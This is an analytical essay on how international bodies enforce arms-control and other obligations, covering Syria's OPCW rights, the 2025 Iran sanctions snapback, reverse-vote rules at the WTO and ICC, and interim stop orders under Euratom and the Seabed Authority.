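Without Russia's veto, the investigation in Syria would have continued in 2017, with no gap before another body could identify those responsible. The sanctions proposed in February 2017 would also have passed, with nine votes in favor, the minimum needed, and three against. But the United States and the European Union had already imposed sanctions on Syria, and Assad's survival depended on Russian aircraft and Iranian money. A UN resolution would have legally required Russia to enforce some restrictions against an ally it was fighting for. It seems very unlikely that this would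 have led Syria to reveal its hidden chemical weapons.

### How Syria got its rights back

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all the required measures. The members changed this condition after Assad's fall. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, a Conference decision of 28 November 2025, let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and stated that this set no precedent.

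The Council restored Syria's rights, including its vote, on 9 July 2026. Qatar submitted the draft and 66 other states co-sponsored it (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). The Council adopted it by consensus (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*), so neither Russia nor China blocked it. Syria's new government had amended the country's declaration and helped inspectors reach sites that had been closed to them.

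The work was far from finished. In May 2026 the OPCW had announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of declared chemical weapons they had confirmed in Syria since 2014, according to a November 2026 report in Asharq Al-Awsat. Earlier that month an OPCW team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons. The Director-General still reports on Syria every month, and the April 2026 report was the 151st (OPCW, 2026). At the Conference in November, the Syrian delegation asked for a timetable for ending the remaining exceptional measures (Arab News, *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*).

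Restoring the rights early was sensible. The people now in charge had not hidden the weapons, they had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and finding everything may take years. But the members replaced a test of completion that an inspector could apply with governments' own judgement of progress. States suspended in future will ask for the same treatment, whatever the 2025 decision says about precedent.

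### When the accused has the veto

Syria needed Russia's protection, but in Ukraine other governments accuse Russia itself of violating the convention. In *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero told the OPCW's members in November 2026 that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the convention forbids. The department relied on a Ukrainian national investigation whose methods the OPCW's staff had endorsed, and called for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

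Russia could veto such an inquiry in the Security Council, but at the OPCW it has one vote out of 193, and in November 2023 it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. If the OPCW's staff named Russia, the Executive Council could recommend suspending its rights, and the Conference could suspend them by two thirds of the votes cast. Many of the governments that abstained over Syria would face heavier pressure, since Russia can offer or withhold far more than Assad could. Even if the vote succeeded, Russia could still veto any sanctions that followed in the Security Council.

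## Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them: Iran

Russia and China could protect North Korea and Syria because each new penalty needed a new resolution. They accepted a different rule for Iran in July 2015, when the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If another party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Diplomats call this "snapback". France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in August 2025. Most of the Council regards the sanctions as back in force, but Russia and China disagree and have prevented UN experts from monitoring the sanctions.

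### How the veto changes sides

Under a reversed vote, a measure takes effect unless a vote stops it. The three-quarters rule for chemical challenge inspections works this way, though no state has a veto there. In the Security Council, reversing the vote also changes who benefits from the veto, because a veto can only defeat a resolution. Normally, a permanent member that opposes sanctions can block them alone by vetoing the resolution that would impose them. Under a reversed vote, a resolution is needed to keep sanctions off, so a permanent member that wants sanctions can veto it, while one that opposes them cannot use its veto to stop them.

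The opponents of sanctions also have to find the nine votes, so abstentions help the accuser, as they do with challenge inspections.

Suppose France wants sanctions back and the other fourteen members do not. An ordinary proposal to restore them would get only France's vote and fail. Under a reversed vote, France could veto the other fourteen's resolution to keep sanctions lifted, and the sanctions would return. The rule therefore favours any permanent member that wants sanctions and gives the majority no extra power.

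### Resolution 2231, step by step

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015 with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. The American delegate said the agreement would cut Iran's centrifuges by two thirds and eliminate 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 on 20 July. The Council's earlier sanctions ended in January 2016, once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps.

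The deal had its own procedure for complaints, which went to a joint commission of the parties and could then go to their foreign ministers or an advisory board. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts this stage at a little over 35 days and points out that a dissatisfied government did not have to go any further. If it did, paragraphs 11 to 13 of the resolution applied:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
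2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notice.
4. If it has not adopted such a resolution, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. The complaining state can halt the process before then by telling the Council that the issue is resolved.

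The complaining state can start the process without a finding of breach from the IAEA or the support of any other government. The sanctions return if the Council does not adopt a resolution to stop them, whatever the reason, so a Council president friendly to Iran could not block them by refusing to hold a vote.

The Council had also agreed on the penalties in advance. Russia and China had voted for all six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, so nobody had to negotiate a new text during a crisis. When the Council promised to cut North Korea's oil supplies, it left the terms to be negotiated later.

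Another clause reversed the vote in Iran's favor. If the joint commission recommended approving a sale of nuclear equipment to Iran, the sale was approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A permanent member that wanted the sale to go ahead could veto the rejection.

But a complaint of non-performance could hurt only Iran. After the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran, as a participant, could presumably have sent the Council a notice, but the notice could only have led to UN sanctions on Iran.

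The resolution would also lapse on 18 October 2025 and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme, unless the sanctions had already returned.

### The notice that most governments ignored

The United States tried to use snapback on 20 August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. Nearly every other Council member answered that the United States was no longer a participant and had no right to file a complaint, according to a memorandum published by Just Security (2020). Only the Dominican Republic supported the United States. In a letter circulated as a document of the United Nations (2020), the United States replied that resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant, which gave it a "fixed right" to start the process.

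The Council's president declined to act on the notice, and no draft came to a vote. The United States held that the sanctions had therefore returned that September. Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, had advised other governments to meet such a claim with "a collective shrug" and not to apply the sanctions. Most did not apply them, and a new American administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

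If the notice was valid, a single government had restored sanctions against the wishes of thirteen of the Council's fifteen members; if not, the notice had no effect. The resolution did not assign anyone to decide whether it was valid, so the argument moved from the vote to the right to start the thirty-day clock. The resolution's drafters could have avoided much of this by stating that a government loses the right to complain when it leaves the deal.

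### Two findings of breach

The IAEA's Board first found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 24 September 2005. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December, fifteen months after the finding.

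The Board made its second finding on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, after a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran had given no "technically credible answers" about where the material came from or where it was now, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News.

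Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Security Council had not authorised any of this. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the way for the attack. Israel did not need the Board's permission and had probably planned the operation long before the vote, but an attack so soon after the vote may discourage other governments from being frank with inspectors.

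The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June because of the danger, and Iran suspended its co-operation. As a result, inspectors lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025. They had to send it by mid-September for its thirty days to end before the resolution lapsed. They offered to support an extension if Iran resumed co-operation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

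On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia's delegate said that it covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including those the United States and Israel had attacked, and called this serious progress. The French delegate disagreed, saying that Iran had taken no specific steps to carry it out and had not revealed where the enriched uranium was.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required draft (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

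The draft fell five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. Requiring a vote to stop the sanctions, rather than to impose them, still decided the outcome. If the Europeans had needed a resolution to impose sanctions, the nine votes on their side would have been just enough to adopt it, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. The members split exactly the same way. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records that Sierra Leone's delegate welcomed the Cairo agreement but said the draft contained no concrete steps with deadlines to restore access or lower enrichment.

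The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, 108 days after the Board's finding. It was still the evening of the 27th in New York, so American officials give that date, while British officials give the 28th.

### Did the sanctions legally return?

The Russian delegate told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia argued that France, Germany and the United Kingdom had broken the deal and so could not invoke it. Russia and Iran also maintain that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. But that argument works only if the European notice was invalid, because under paragraph 9 the Council's consideration ends only if the sanctions have not already returned.

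The accusation against the Europeans has some substance, because they had kept sanctions on Iran that the deal scheduled for removal in October 2023. The International Court of Justice held in its Namibia opinion that a party cannot keep the rights it claims from a relationship if it does not meet its own obligations under it. China's delegate put more of the blame on the American withdrawal, which he said had left Iran "with no choice" but to reduce its compliance.

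The British delegate answered that paragraph 11 required only a notice from a participant. She was right about the wording, since paragraph 10 encourages the parties to use the deal's own procedure first but does not require this. Under the deal itself, however, the complaining government is asked to describe its efforts to exhaust that procedure. Unlike the United States in 2020, the three European governments had never left the deal.

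Their case is therefore stronger, but no court has ruled on it, and each government has acted on its own reading of the text. The same text led to almost no new sanctions in 2020. It had more effect in 2025 because far more governments accepted the notice.

### Sanctions without monitors

According to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), the reinstated resolutions freeze Iranian assets abroad, prohibit arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. They also revived a Security Council sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the snapback clause did not supply the chair the committee needs or the members the panel needs.

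By September 2026 the committee still had no chair and could not work, because Council members had not agreed on who should lead their committees that year. In April Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended the panel before it had any experts. Eleven members voted for the renewal, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

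The British ambassador insisted that the sanctions remained "fully in force". As with North Korea, the panel's mandate needed renewal but the sanctions did not, so the vetoes ended only the monitoring.

Russia and China have had less success in keeping Iran off the Council's agenda. The agenda is a procedural matter, so they cannot veto the majority's decision to keep discussing Iran. They lost by 11 votes to 2 when the United States held the chair, Dawn reported, and by the same margin on 27 October 2026.

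The United States has looked for a way around the veto, as Massoud (2026) reported in early October in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. NDTV mentions a team of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as one possibility, modelled on the group that replaced the North Korea panel. Such a team could publish evidence about banks and ships, but it could not inspect an Iranian enrichment plant.

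### Inspections after the return of sanctions

Iran declared the Cairo agreement void in November 2025, after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution criticising Iran. A second war began at the end of February 2026. On 10 June the Board decided by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, that information and access were "essential and urgent". It had used the same words about North Korea's suspected waste stores in 1993. Iran did not comply, and on 9 September the Board reported the case to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in twenty years.

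In 2006 the Council imposed sanctions after the Board reported Iran. This time, at least in the majority's view, the sanctions had already been back for almost a year when the Board reported, and any further penalty would need Russian and Chinese consent. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called Council action unlikely. Russia, China and Iran had jointly declared that the referral lacked a legal basis.

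Grossi told the Council on 27 October that inspectors in Iran were working only at the Bushehr power reactor, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA had called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". That may be true of some of them, but Grossi said Iran was also withholding information and access at sites that had not been attacked. President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

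It is difficult to judge whether the sanctions made inspections harder. Iran had warned in 2015, in a statement noted in resolution 2231, that it would treat their return as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. But the inspectors had left two months before the European notice, and Iran had stopped observing some of the deal's limits in 2019. The bombing was probably the main reason inspections became harder. The sanctions then removed one reason for Iran to let the inspectors back in, and they have not forced it to do so.

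Much of the economic pressure on Iran comes from the United States. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the United States penalised 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators on 23 November 2026. The US Treasury had identified about $14.7 billion of financial activity since January 2025 that might be linked to Iranian shadow banking. Some of the suspected routes ran through banks in mainland China, Singapore and the United Kingdom. So even the United Kingdom, which had asked for the UN sanctions, had trouble policing Iranian money in its own banks. In early December, the firm's lawyers thought a mutual end to hostilities was unlikely.

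### Trade disputes and criminal cases

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Criminal Court also have procedures that go ahead unless a vote stops them. In both, as in Iran's case, some supporting decisions still need ordinary agreement.

| System | The measure takes effect unless | Who can make sure it does | What still needs ordinary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2231 | The Security Council votes within 30 days to keep sanctions lifted | A permanent member, once a participant has given notice | The committee's chair and the panel's experts |
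| WTO rulings | Every member present agrees to reject the ruling | The government that won | The appointment of appeal judges |
| International Criminal Court | The Security Council votes to suspend the case for 12 months | Any permanent member | A Council referral of crimes outside the court's normal reach |

Before 1995, trade rulings took effect only if every government agreed, so the loser could block a ruling against it. WTO members now adopt a ruling unless all those present, including the winner, agree to reject it, a rule trade lawyers call reverse consensus. A similar rule covers permission to retaliate with tariffs if the loser does not comply.

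No great power can stop a ruling under this rule, but the United States found a way to stop appeals from being heard. Appointing judges to the WTO's appeal body still requires ordinary consensus, which the United States refused to join. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear an appeal. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing, because members may not adopt it while the appeal is pending. In 2020 the European Union, China and several other WTO members responded by agreeing to arbitrate appeals among themselves. Russia and China did much the same to the Iran panel as the United States did to the appeal body when they rejected the panel's candidates.

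The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. A 1994 draft of its statute would have required the Security Council's permission for any prosecution arising from a situation the Council was handling under Chapter VII. Any permanent member could then have protected a suspect by vetoing the permission. Article 16 of the final 1998 statute, which reflects a proposal by Singapore, instead lets the court proceed unless the Council adopts a Chapter VII resolution asking it to wait. The request lasts twelve months, and the Council can renew it.

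In November 2013, African governments tried to use Article 16 to suspend the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president. Seven Council members voted in favor and eight abstained, so the resolution fell two votes short of the nine it needed. Under the 1994 draft, if the Council had been handling the situation under Chapter VII, the prosecutor would have needed nine votes to proceed.

### Who carries the measure out, and against whom

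When sanctions return unless a vote stops them, their legal status can change overnight, but governments still have to enforce them, for example by having customs officers search ships. Governments don't always meet such obligations. Mongolia, a member of the International Criminal Court, had a duty to arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, eighteen months after the court issued a warrant for him, but it gave him a ceremonial welcome and did not arrest him. In trade disputes, the winning country has to retaliate itself. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling and in 2013 obtained permission to retaliate for up to $21 million a year, but it is too small to do the United States much harm.

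The legal status of the revived resolutions is still useful. A bank's lawyers will take them into account even if its government dislikes them, and a state that wants to stop an Iranian arms shipment can cite a binding decision. The sanctions have the least effect when the states unwilling to enforce them are also the target's main partners. Britain has accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine, and Russia, which denies that the sanctions exist, is unlikely to cut off its own supply to comply with them.

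Great powers have also been careful about where they accept a reversed vote. Russia and China agreed to one for sanctions on Iran in 2015, but paragraph 27 of the resolution states that nothing in the deal sets a precedent for any other state. No permanent member has agreed to let another restore UN sanctions against it this way. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court.

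The United States went further in 2002, when it wanted peacekeepers from countries outside the International Criminal Court to be exempt from prosecution. It first vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia. Two weeks later, the Security Council unanimously asked the court not to investigate or prosecute such peacekeepers for twelve months. Washington had used its veto over peacekeeping to get the votes it needed under Article 16. It obtained one renewal in 2003 but abandoned its attempt at a second in 2004 for lack of support.

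France and the United Kingdom, however, did join the International Criminal Court, so a rival's veto could keep a case against their own soldiers going. All five permanent members of the Security Council also belong to the WTO, where each can lose a case and face tariffs. But a large economy can tolerate a tariff, and the American government disabled the WTO's appeal body when it came to dislike the rulings. Under a reversed vote, a great power could have to close a weapons plant at a rival's request, which would be a much heavier loss.

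## Interim stop orders in existing treaties

A few treaties let an international body act first and defend its decision afterwards. The European Commission can order an urgent inspection of a civil nuclear plant before a judge has approved it, and the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority can restrict a deep-sea mining operation for up to 90 days. In 1954 Britain and the United States wanted a similar power over nuclear weapons work, but the Soviet Union refused. No inspector could order Iran to switch off a centrifuge during the thirty days between the three European governments' complaint and the return of sanctions.

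### Five features of a stop order

An interim stop order can be strong or almost useless, depending on who may issue it, what evidence they need, how long it lasts, who reviews it, and what happens if the reviewing body deadlocks.

An inspector inside a plant can order a stop within minutes, while a council of states may need weeks. An order that requires proof of a breach will often come too late, but allowing orders on suspicion will force some innocent operators to close. A short time limit and a prompt review reduce the harm to those operators.

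If a council deadlocks over a stop order, the order's default rule determines whether it stays in force. Suppose an inspector closes a uranium plant for 30 days and a council of states then splits over what to do. If the order lapses unless the council confirms it, the plant reopens, and the operator's allies only had to prevent a decision. If the order stands until the council cancels it, the plant stays shut, and those allies have to find the votes to reopen it, as Iran's allies had to find votes in 2025.

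Unlike a sanction, an interim stop order does not require a finding of breach. An appeal can usually suspend a fine until a court has heard the case, but it should not suspend a stop order, which is meant to halt work before the court rules.

International courts can also order a halt through provisional measures, but only after a state brings a case. In February 2015, Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Ghana's oil drilling in waters that both countries claimed. After hearing both sides, the judges decided in about two months. They prohibited new drilling but let Ghana continue work already under way, partly because a complete stop could have cost it a great deal. Courts are well suited to protecting each side's rights during a lawsuit, but they have no staff on site to notice a problem and act the same day.

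Withdrawing assistance is weaker than an order to stop. When the IAEA suspended most of its aid to North Korea in 1994, that decision did not oblige the operators at Yongbyon to stop work. The difference is smaller if the agency owns or supplies the fuel, because a reactor without fuel has to close even if no one has legally ordered it to.

### The Western proposals of 1954

In April 1954 the UN Disarmament Commission set up a subcommittee of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which met privately in London. On 25 May the Americans gave it a working paper on a "control organ", the diplomats' term for a monitoring agency. The paper's title, recorded in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, referred to control organs with "appropriate rights, powers, and functions".

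The American delegate James Wadsworth listed some of those powers that October, when the argument moved to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The control organ would have no army, but it could suspend a country's allocation of nuclear material and, if necessary, close factories that used it, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 687th Meeting* (1954). Wadsworth said the organ would use these powers after it had found a violation, so they were partly penalties.

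Selwyn Lloyd, the British delegate, came much closer to an interim stop order in a speech on 15 October. He wanted inspectors stationed permanently in every plant that produced, processed or used nuclear fuel, with "the initial right to stop the work at once". He contrasted this with another school of thought, under which an inspector could only serve notice of a breach. The control organ would then call on the government to stop, and the Security Council would eventually decide on punishment.

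Lloyd wanted inspectors to have the power to stop work because a nuclear plant could be misused quickly. The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky had quoted Baruch as saying that a slight movement of a control gauge could switch a plant from peaceful to military production. Lloyd accepted this and argued that if somebody could move the gauge in a minute, an inspector had to be able to tell the manager to move it back. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 690th Meeting* (1954), he contrasted this with building a battleship, which takes years and leaves diplomats plenty of time to argue. Where nuclear fuel was involved, he wanted "the argument, the wrangle, the litigation" to come after the work had stopped.

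The gauge was a poor example because it oversimplified. Turning a power plant's output into a bomb takes much longer than a minute, as the American consultants of 1946 had explained. But the argument for speed still holds, because an operator can remove material quickly, and North Korea later destroyed the evidence in its reactor within weeks.

Under Lloyd's proposal, the operator could also appeal against an inspector's order and might receive compensation if the inspector had been wrong. Lloyd left many details open, including how long an order would last and who would hear the appeal. He acknowledged that turning his idea into a practical code would need much detailed work.

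A factory manager might refuse to obey, with his government's support. The case would then go to the Security Council, but Lloyd expected the Council to face a much simpler question. Its members would need to agree only on whether the manager had disobeyed a lawful order, not on what the gauge had shown or how much plutonium was missing. A permanent member could still veto the response, but it would be defending an open refusal, which is harder to dismiss as a measuring error. Other governments would also have been warned on the first day.

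He said that if a great power deliberately broke the treaty, either a world war would follow or the treaty would collapse, and he thought collapse more likely. So he meant his stop order mainly for smaller violations, which may well be the most common, such as when a local manager exceeded his quota or a government tested how much it could get away with.

### The Soviet objection

According to Wadsworth, the Soviet representative in London had said categorically that the control organ could only refer violations to the Security Council. Paul Martin, the Canadian delegate, said that Vyshinsky had repeated this twice in October. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 688th Meeting* (1954), Martin called it "wholly inadequate" that the organ could not stop a violation immediately, pending an investigation. Both accounts come from opponents of the Soviet position, but they agree with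 the Soviet plan of 1947, which left even minor penalties to the Council.

Vyshinsky suggested that the Security Council would normally consider the control organ's recommendations under Chapter VI of the Charter, where parties to a dispute may not vote. If so, the Soviet Union could not have vetoed measures against itself. Lloyd correctly replied that enforcement came under Chapter VII, where the veto applied in full. Lloyd accepted that the most severe sanctions must be left to the Council, but wanted a body without a veto to order all lesser measures. The Greek delegate, Alexis Kyrou, proposed instead that the five permanent members formally give up their veto in disarmament cases.

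The Soviet Union's objection that continuous inspection would turn into management was stronger than the one about the Security Council. Its delegates had raised it in 1947, and Lloyd now described his resident inspectors as exercising "something akin to managerial control". They would work alongside the management and share all its secrets. A power to stop work at once requires someone on site who understands the work, so the Soviet Union could fairly see this as more than inspection. Martin answered that the Western governments had proposed only what they would accept at home. Those governments also expected the Soviet Union to refuse, so the offer was never tested.

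The debate ended in a compromise on wording. By 25 October the Soviet Union had joined the four Western members in sponsoring a Canadian draft resolution, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 699th Meeting* (1954). A draft text from that session, published by the United Nations, called for a control organ with powers "adequate to guarantee the effective observance" of the agreed limits. The word "adequate" left open whether the organ could order a stop, as Lloyd could read it, or only write to the Security Council, as Vyshinsky could.

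On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union made new proposals in the subcommittee. It admitted that a state might make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out, and it offered permanent control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The control organ would still have sent its recommendations against violators to the Security Council. That September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all his government's earlier positions, including the working paper of May 1954. Neither side ever had to specify how long an inspector's order would last.

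### Euratom: enter now, ask the judge afterwards

Six Western European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) by treaty in 1957. The European Commission now monitors the civil nuclear industry for Euratom, and its inspectors check that operators use nuclear material only for the purpose they have declared. Unlike the IAEA, the Commission can issue binding decisions directly to companies.

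Article 81 of the Euratom treaty gives inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people they need. If somebody opposes an inspection, the Commission applies for an order to the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If there is "danger in delay", the Commission may issue the order itself and then submit it to the President for approval. In either case, the national authorities must make sure that the inspectors get in.

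This is the sequence Lloyd wanted, with action before litigation. Article 81 also avoids the problem of a deadlocked council, because a single judge reviews the order. If the judge refused to approve it, the decision would presumably come too late to keep the inspectors out, though the company might then ask a court to exclude what they had found.

But the order covers only access. An inspector who enters a plant under Article 81 and finds undeclared uranium cannot use that article to halt production. The Commission can instead use Article 82 to direct a member state to end a breach by a set date. If the state does not comply, the Commission or any other member can take it directly to the Court, and no member can veto the lawsuit. This procedure is still slower than ordering the plant manager to stop production.

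### A plant under administration, 1990

Article 83 lets the Commission impose four sanctions on a company, listed in order of severity. The mildest is a warning, followed by the loss of financial or technical help. For a more serious breach, the Commission may place the company under outside administrators for up to four months or take away some or all of its nuclear material.

It imposed administrators on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company that made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany, after the company accidentally sent uranium to the United States. On 8 May 1990 employees left a pallet outside near some empty containers and forgot about it. The pallet held three boxes containing about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material. Three days later another employee noticed radioactivity labels on the containers, assumed somebody had forgotten to remove them, and replaced them with labels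 marked "empty". An ordinary haulage company drove the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane carried it to Seattle. The company's American parent discovered it on 15 May during a routine radiation check.

The Lingen company reported the mistake to the Commission the next day. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) found that the company had exported nuclear material without notice and kept inaccurate records, though not on purpose. The yearly stock check had found a discrepancy of only about 0.1 per cent. The Commission nevertheless considered a warning too mild, because the uranium could have been enriched further and the company had no second check that would have caught the error.

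The administrators could enter every office, read every document, and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff, but the decision confined them to safeguards. Their job was to correct the company's internal rules and make sure people followed them. The Commission did not order the plant to stop making fuel, and nobody suggested that it should.

| Date in 1990 | Step | Days since the company's report |
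|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Company reports the export to the Commission | 0 |
| 29 May | State officials visit the plant and order stronger security | 13 |
| 13 July | Commission holds a hearing | 58 |
| 1 August | Commission decides on administration | 77 |
| 21 August | Administrators begin work | 97 |
| 6 October | Company appeals to the Court | 143 |
| 7 December | Court orders immediate enforcement | 205 |
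| 21 December | Administration ends | 219 |

The Commission took more than three months to put anybody in charge, a reasonable time for imposing a penalty but far too long in an emergency. The environment ministry of Lower Saxony, the German state where the plant stood, acted within two weeks. National regulators can often intervene at a plant fastest, so an international agency may get quicker results by persuading one of them to act, unless the government is part of the problem.

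The treaty also requires the Commission to choose the administrators jointly with the state concerned, in this case Germany. The German government agreed in a letter of 15 August, the last day the Commission had allowed, and the Commission appointed the administrators five days later (European Commission, 1990). If Germany had rejected every candidate, the Commission would have had to choose another sanction or begin a separate dispute with Germany. In practice, a government could therefore delay this sanction against one of its own companies.

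An appeal normally suspends an Article 83 sanction, unless the Court orders the Commission's decision to take effect at once. The company appealed on 6 October, and the Commission did not ask for immediate enforcement until 7 November. The sanction was therefore formally suspended for 62 of the 122 days set aside for the administrators. The suspension made little difference, because the company did not object to the administrators finishing their work. It argued that it had already improved its checks and that the Commission could have sent more inspectors instead. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) relied on the company's co-operation when it ordered enforcement, two weeks before the administration was due to end.

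A company that wanted to keep the administrators out could have appealed on the first day and used up much of the four months. The Court might have moved faster, but the treaty set no deadline for it. The company in this case had also argued that its breach was already over and that the penalty was disproportionate. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) addressed those points two years after the administrators had left.

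Article 83 is therefore a sanction with a time limit. It requires an established breach, and the operator benefits from any delay in court. Later cases confirm that the Commission uses it cautiously, to correct bad record-keeping or other lapses. According to UK Parliament's *Euratom treaty*, a British minister told the House of Commons that the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority had received one sanction, a warning in March 1992 over a facility at Dounreay. Another Article 83 decision, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006), concerned the operator of the Sellafield nuclear site.

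Withdrawing nuclear material could be a much more powerful sanction. Under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants, though companies have the right to use it. An agency that removes its own fuel can close a plant without arguing about who runs it. The Americans had wanted this power in 1946. Europe adopted it, but an appeal suspends the withdrawal, as it does the other sanctions.

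### Emergency orders on the seabed

The clearest interim stop order in force protects the seabed. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining for metals in the seabed beyond national waters under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Companies and government agencies need sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority.

Under Article 162(2)(w) of the convention, the Authority's 36-state Council can issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including orders to suspend or adjust operations. Under Article 165(2)(k), the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, can recommend such an order, and the Council must give the recommendation priority.

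The convention also separates these orders from penalties. The Authority can suspend or end the contract of a miner that has seriously and persistently broken the rules, or impose a fine. Under Article 18 of the convention's third annex, it must give the miner a reasonable chance to go to court before it carries out any of these penalties. Emergency orders to prevent harm are exempt from this requirement and take effect at once. Article 83 of the Euratom treaty does not distinguish between penalties and preventive orders in this way.

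Governments have changed the voting rule for emergency orders. Under the 1982 text of Article 161(8), an order needed the support of three quarters of the Council members voting, and it expired after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. Any one of the 36 members could therefore have ended an order after 30 days by objecting to its confirmation.

A 1994 agreement, made to win over industrial countries that had stayed out of the convention, replaced that rule. If efforts at consensus fail, an emergency order now needs two thirds of the votes, and it also fails if a majority in any of the Council's voting groups opposes it. One group consists of four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, so three investors can now block an order that the other 33 members support, even though their own companies might be running the damaging operation. The agreement also set aside the paragraph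 that contained the 30-day limit, so an order that passes no longer has a clear expiry date and is harder for a single country to end.

The Council does not sit all year, so the Authority's exploration rules give the Secretary-General a role in emergencies. A contractor must report any incident that causes or threatens serious harm. Until the Council acts, the Secretary-General takes whatever temporary measures are practical and reasonable to prevent or contain the damage. These measures last for 90 days or until the Council decides what to do, whichever comes first.

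This arrangement is fast because one official can act without a vote. But if the Council is deadlocked when the 90 days run out, the measures end and the contractor may resume work. The contractor's allies therefore only need to keep the Council from agreeing, and the investors' group gives them an easy way to do so.

If a contractor ignores an emergency order, the Council can have someone else take the necessary measures. To make enforcement realistic, contractors must guarantee, before they test their mining equipment, that they have the money and technical means to comply. The Authority has no fleet, so it would probably have to ask the sponsoring state or the ship's country of registration for help.

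The Council does not appear to have issued any emergency orders in the Authority's first thirty years, partly because large-scale mining had not begun, and surveys and small tests rarely threaten serious harm. The one notable use of the Secretary-General's temporary powers was against protesters. In November 2023, Greenpeace activists boarded a ship doing research for a mining contractor in the Pacific, and Secretary-General Michael Lodge told the protesters to stay 500 metres away. A Dutch court then ordered the activists off the ship but allowed the protest around it to continue.

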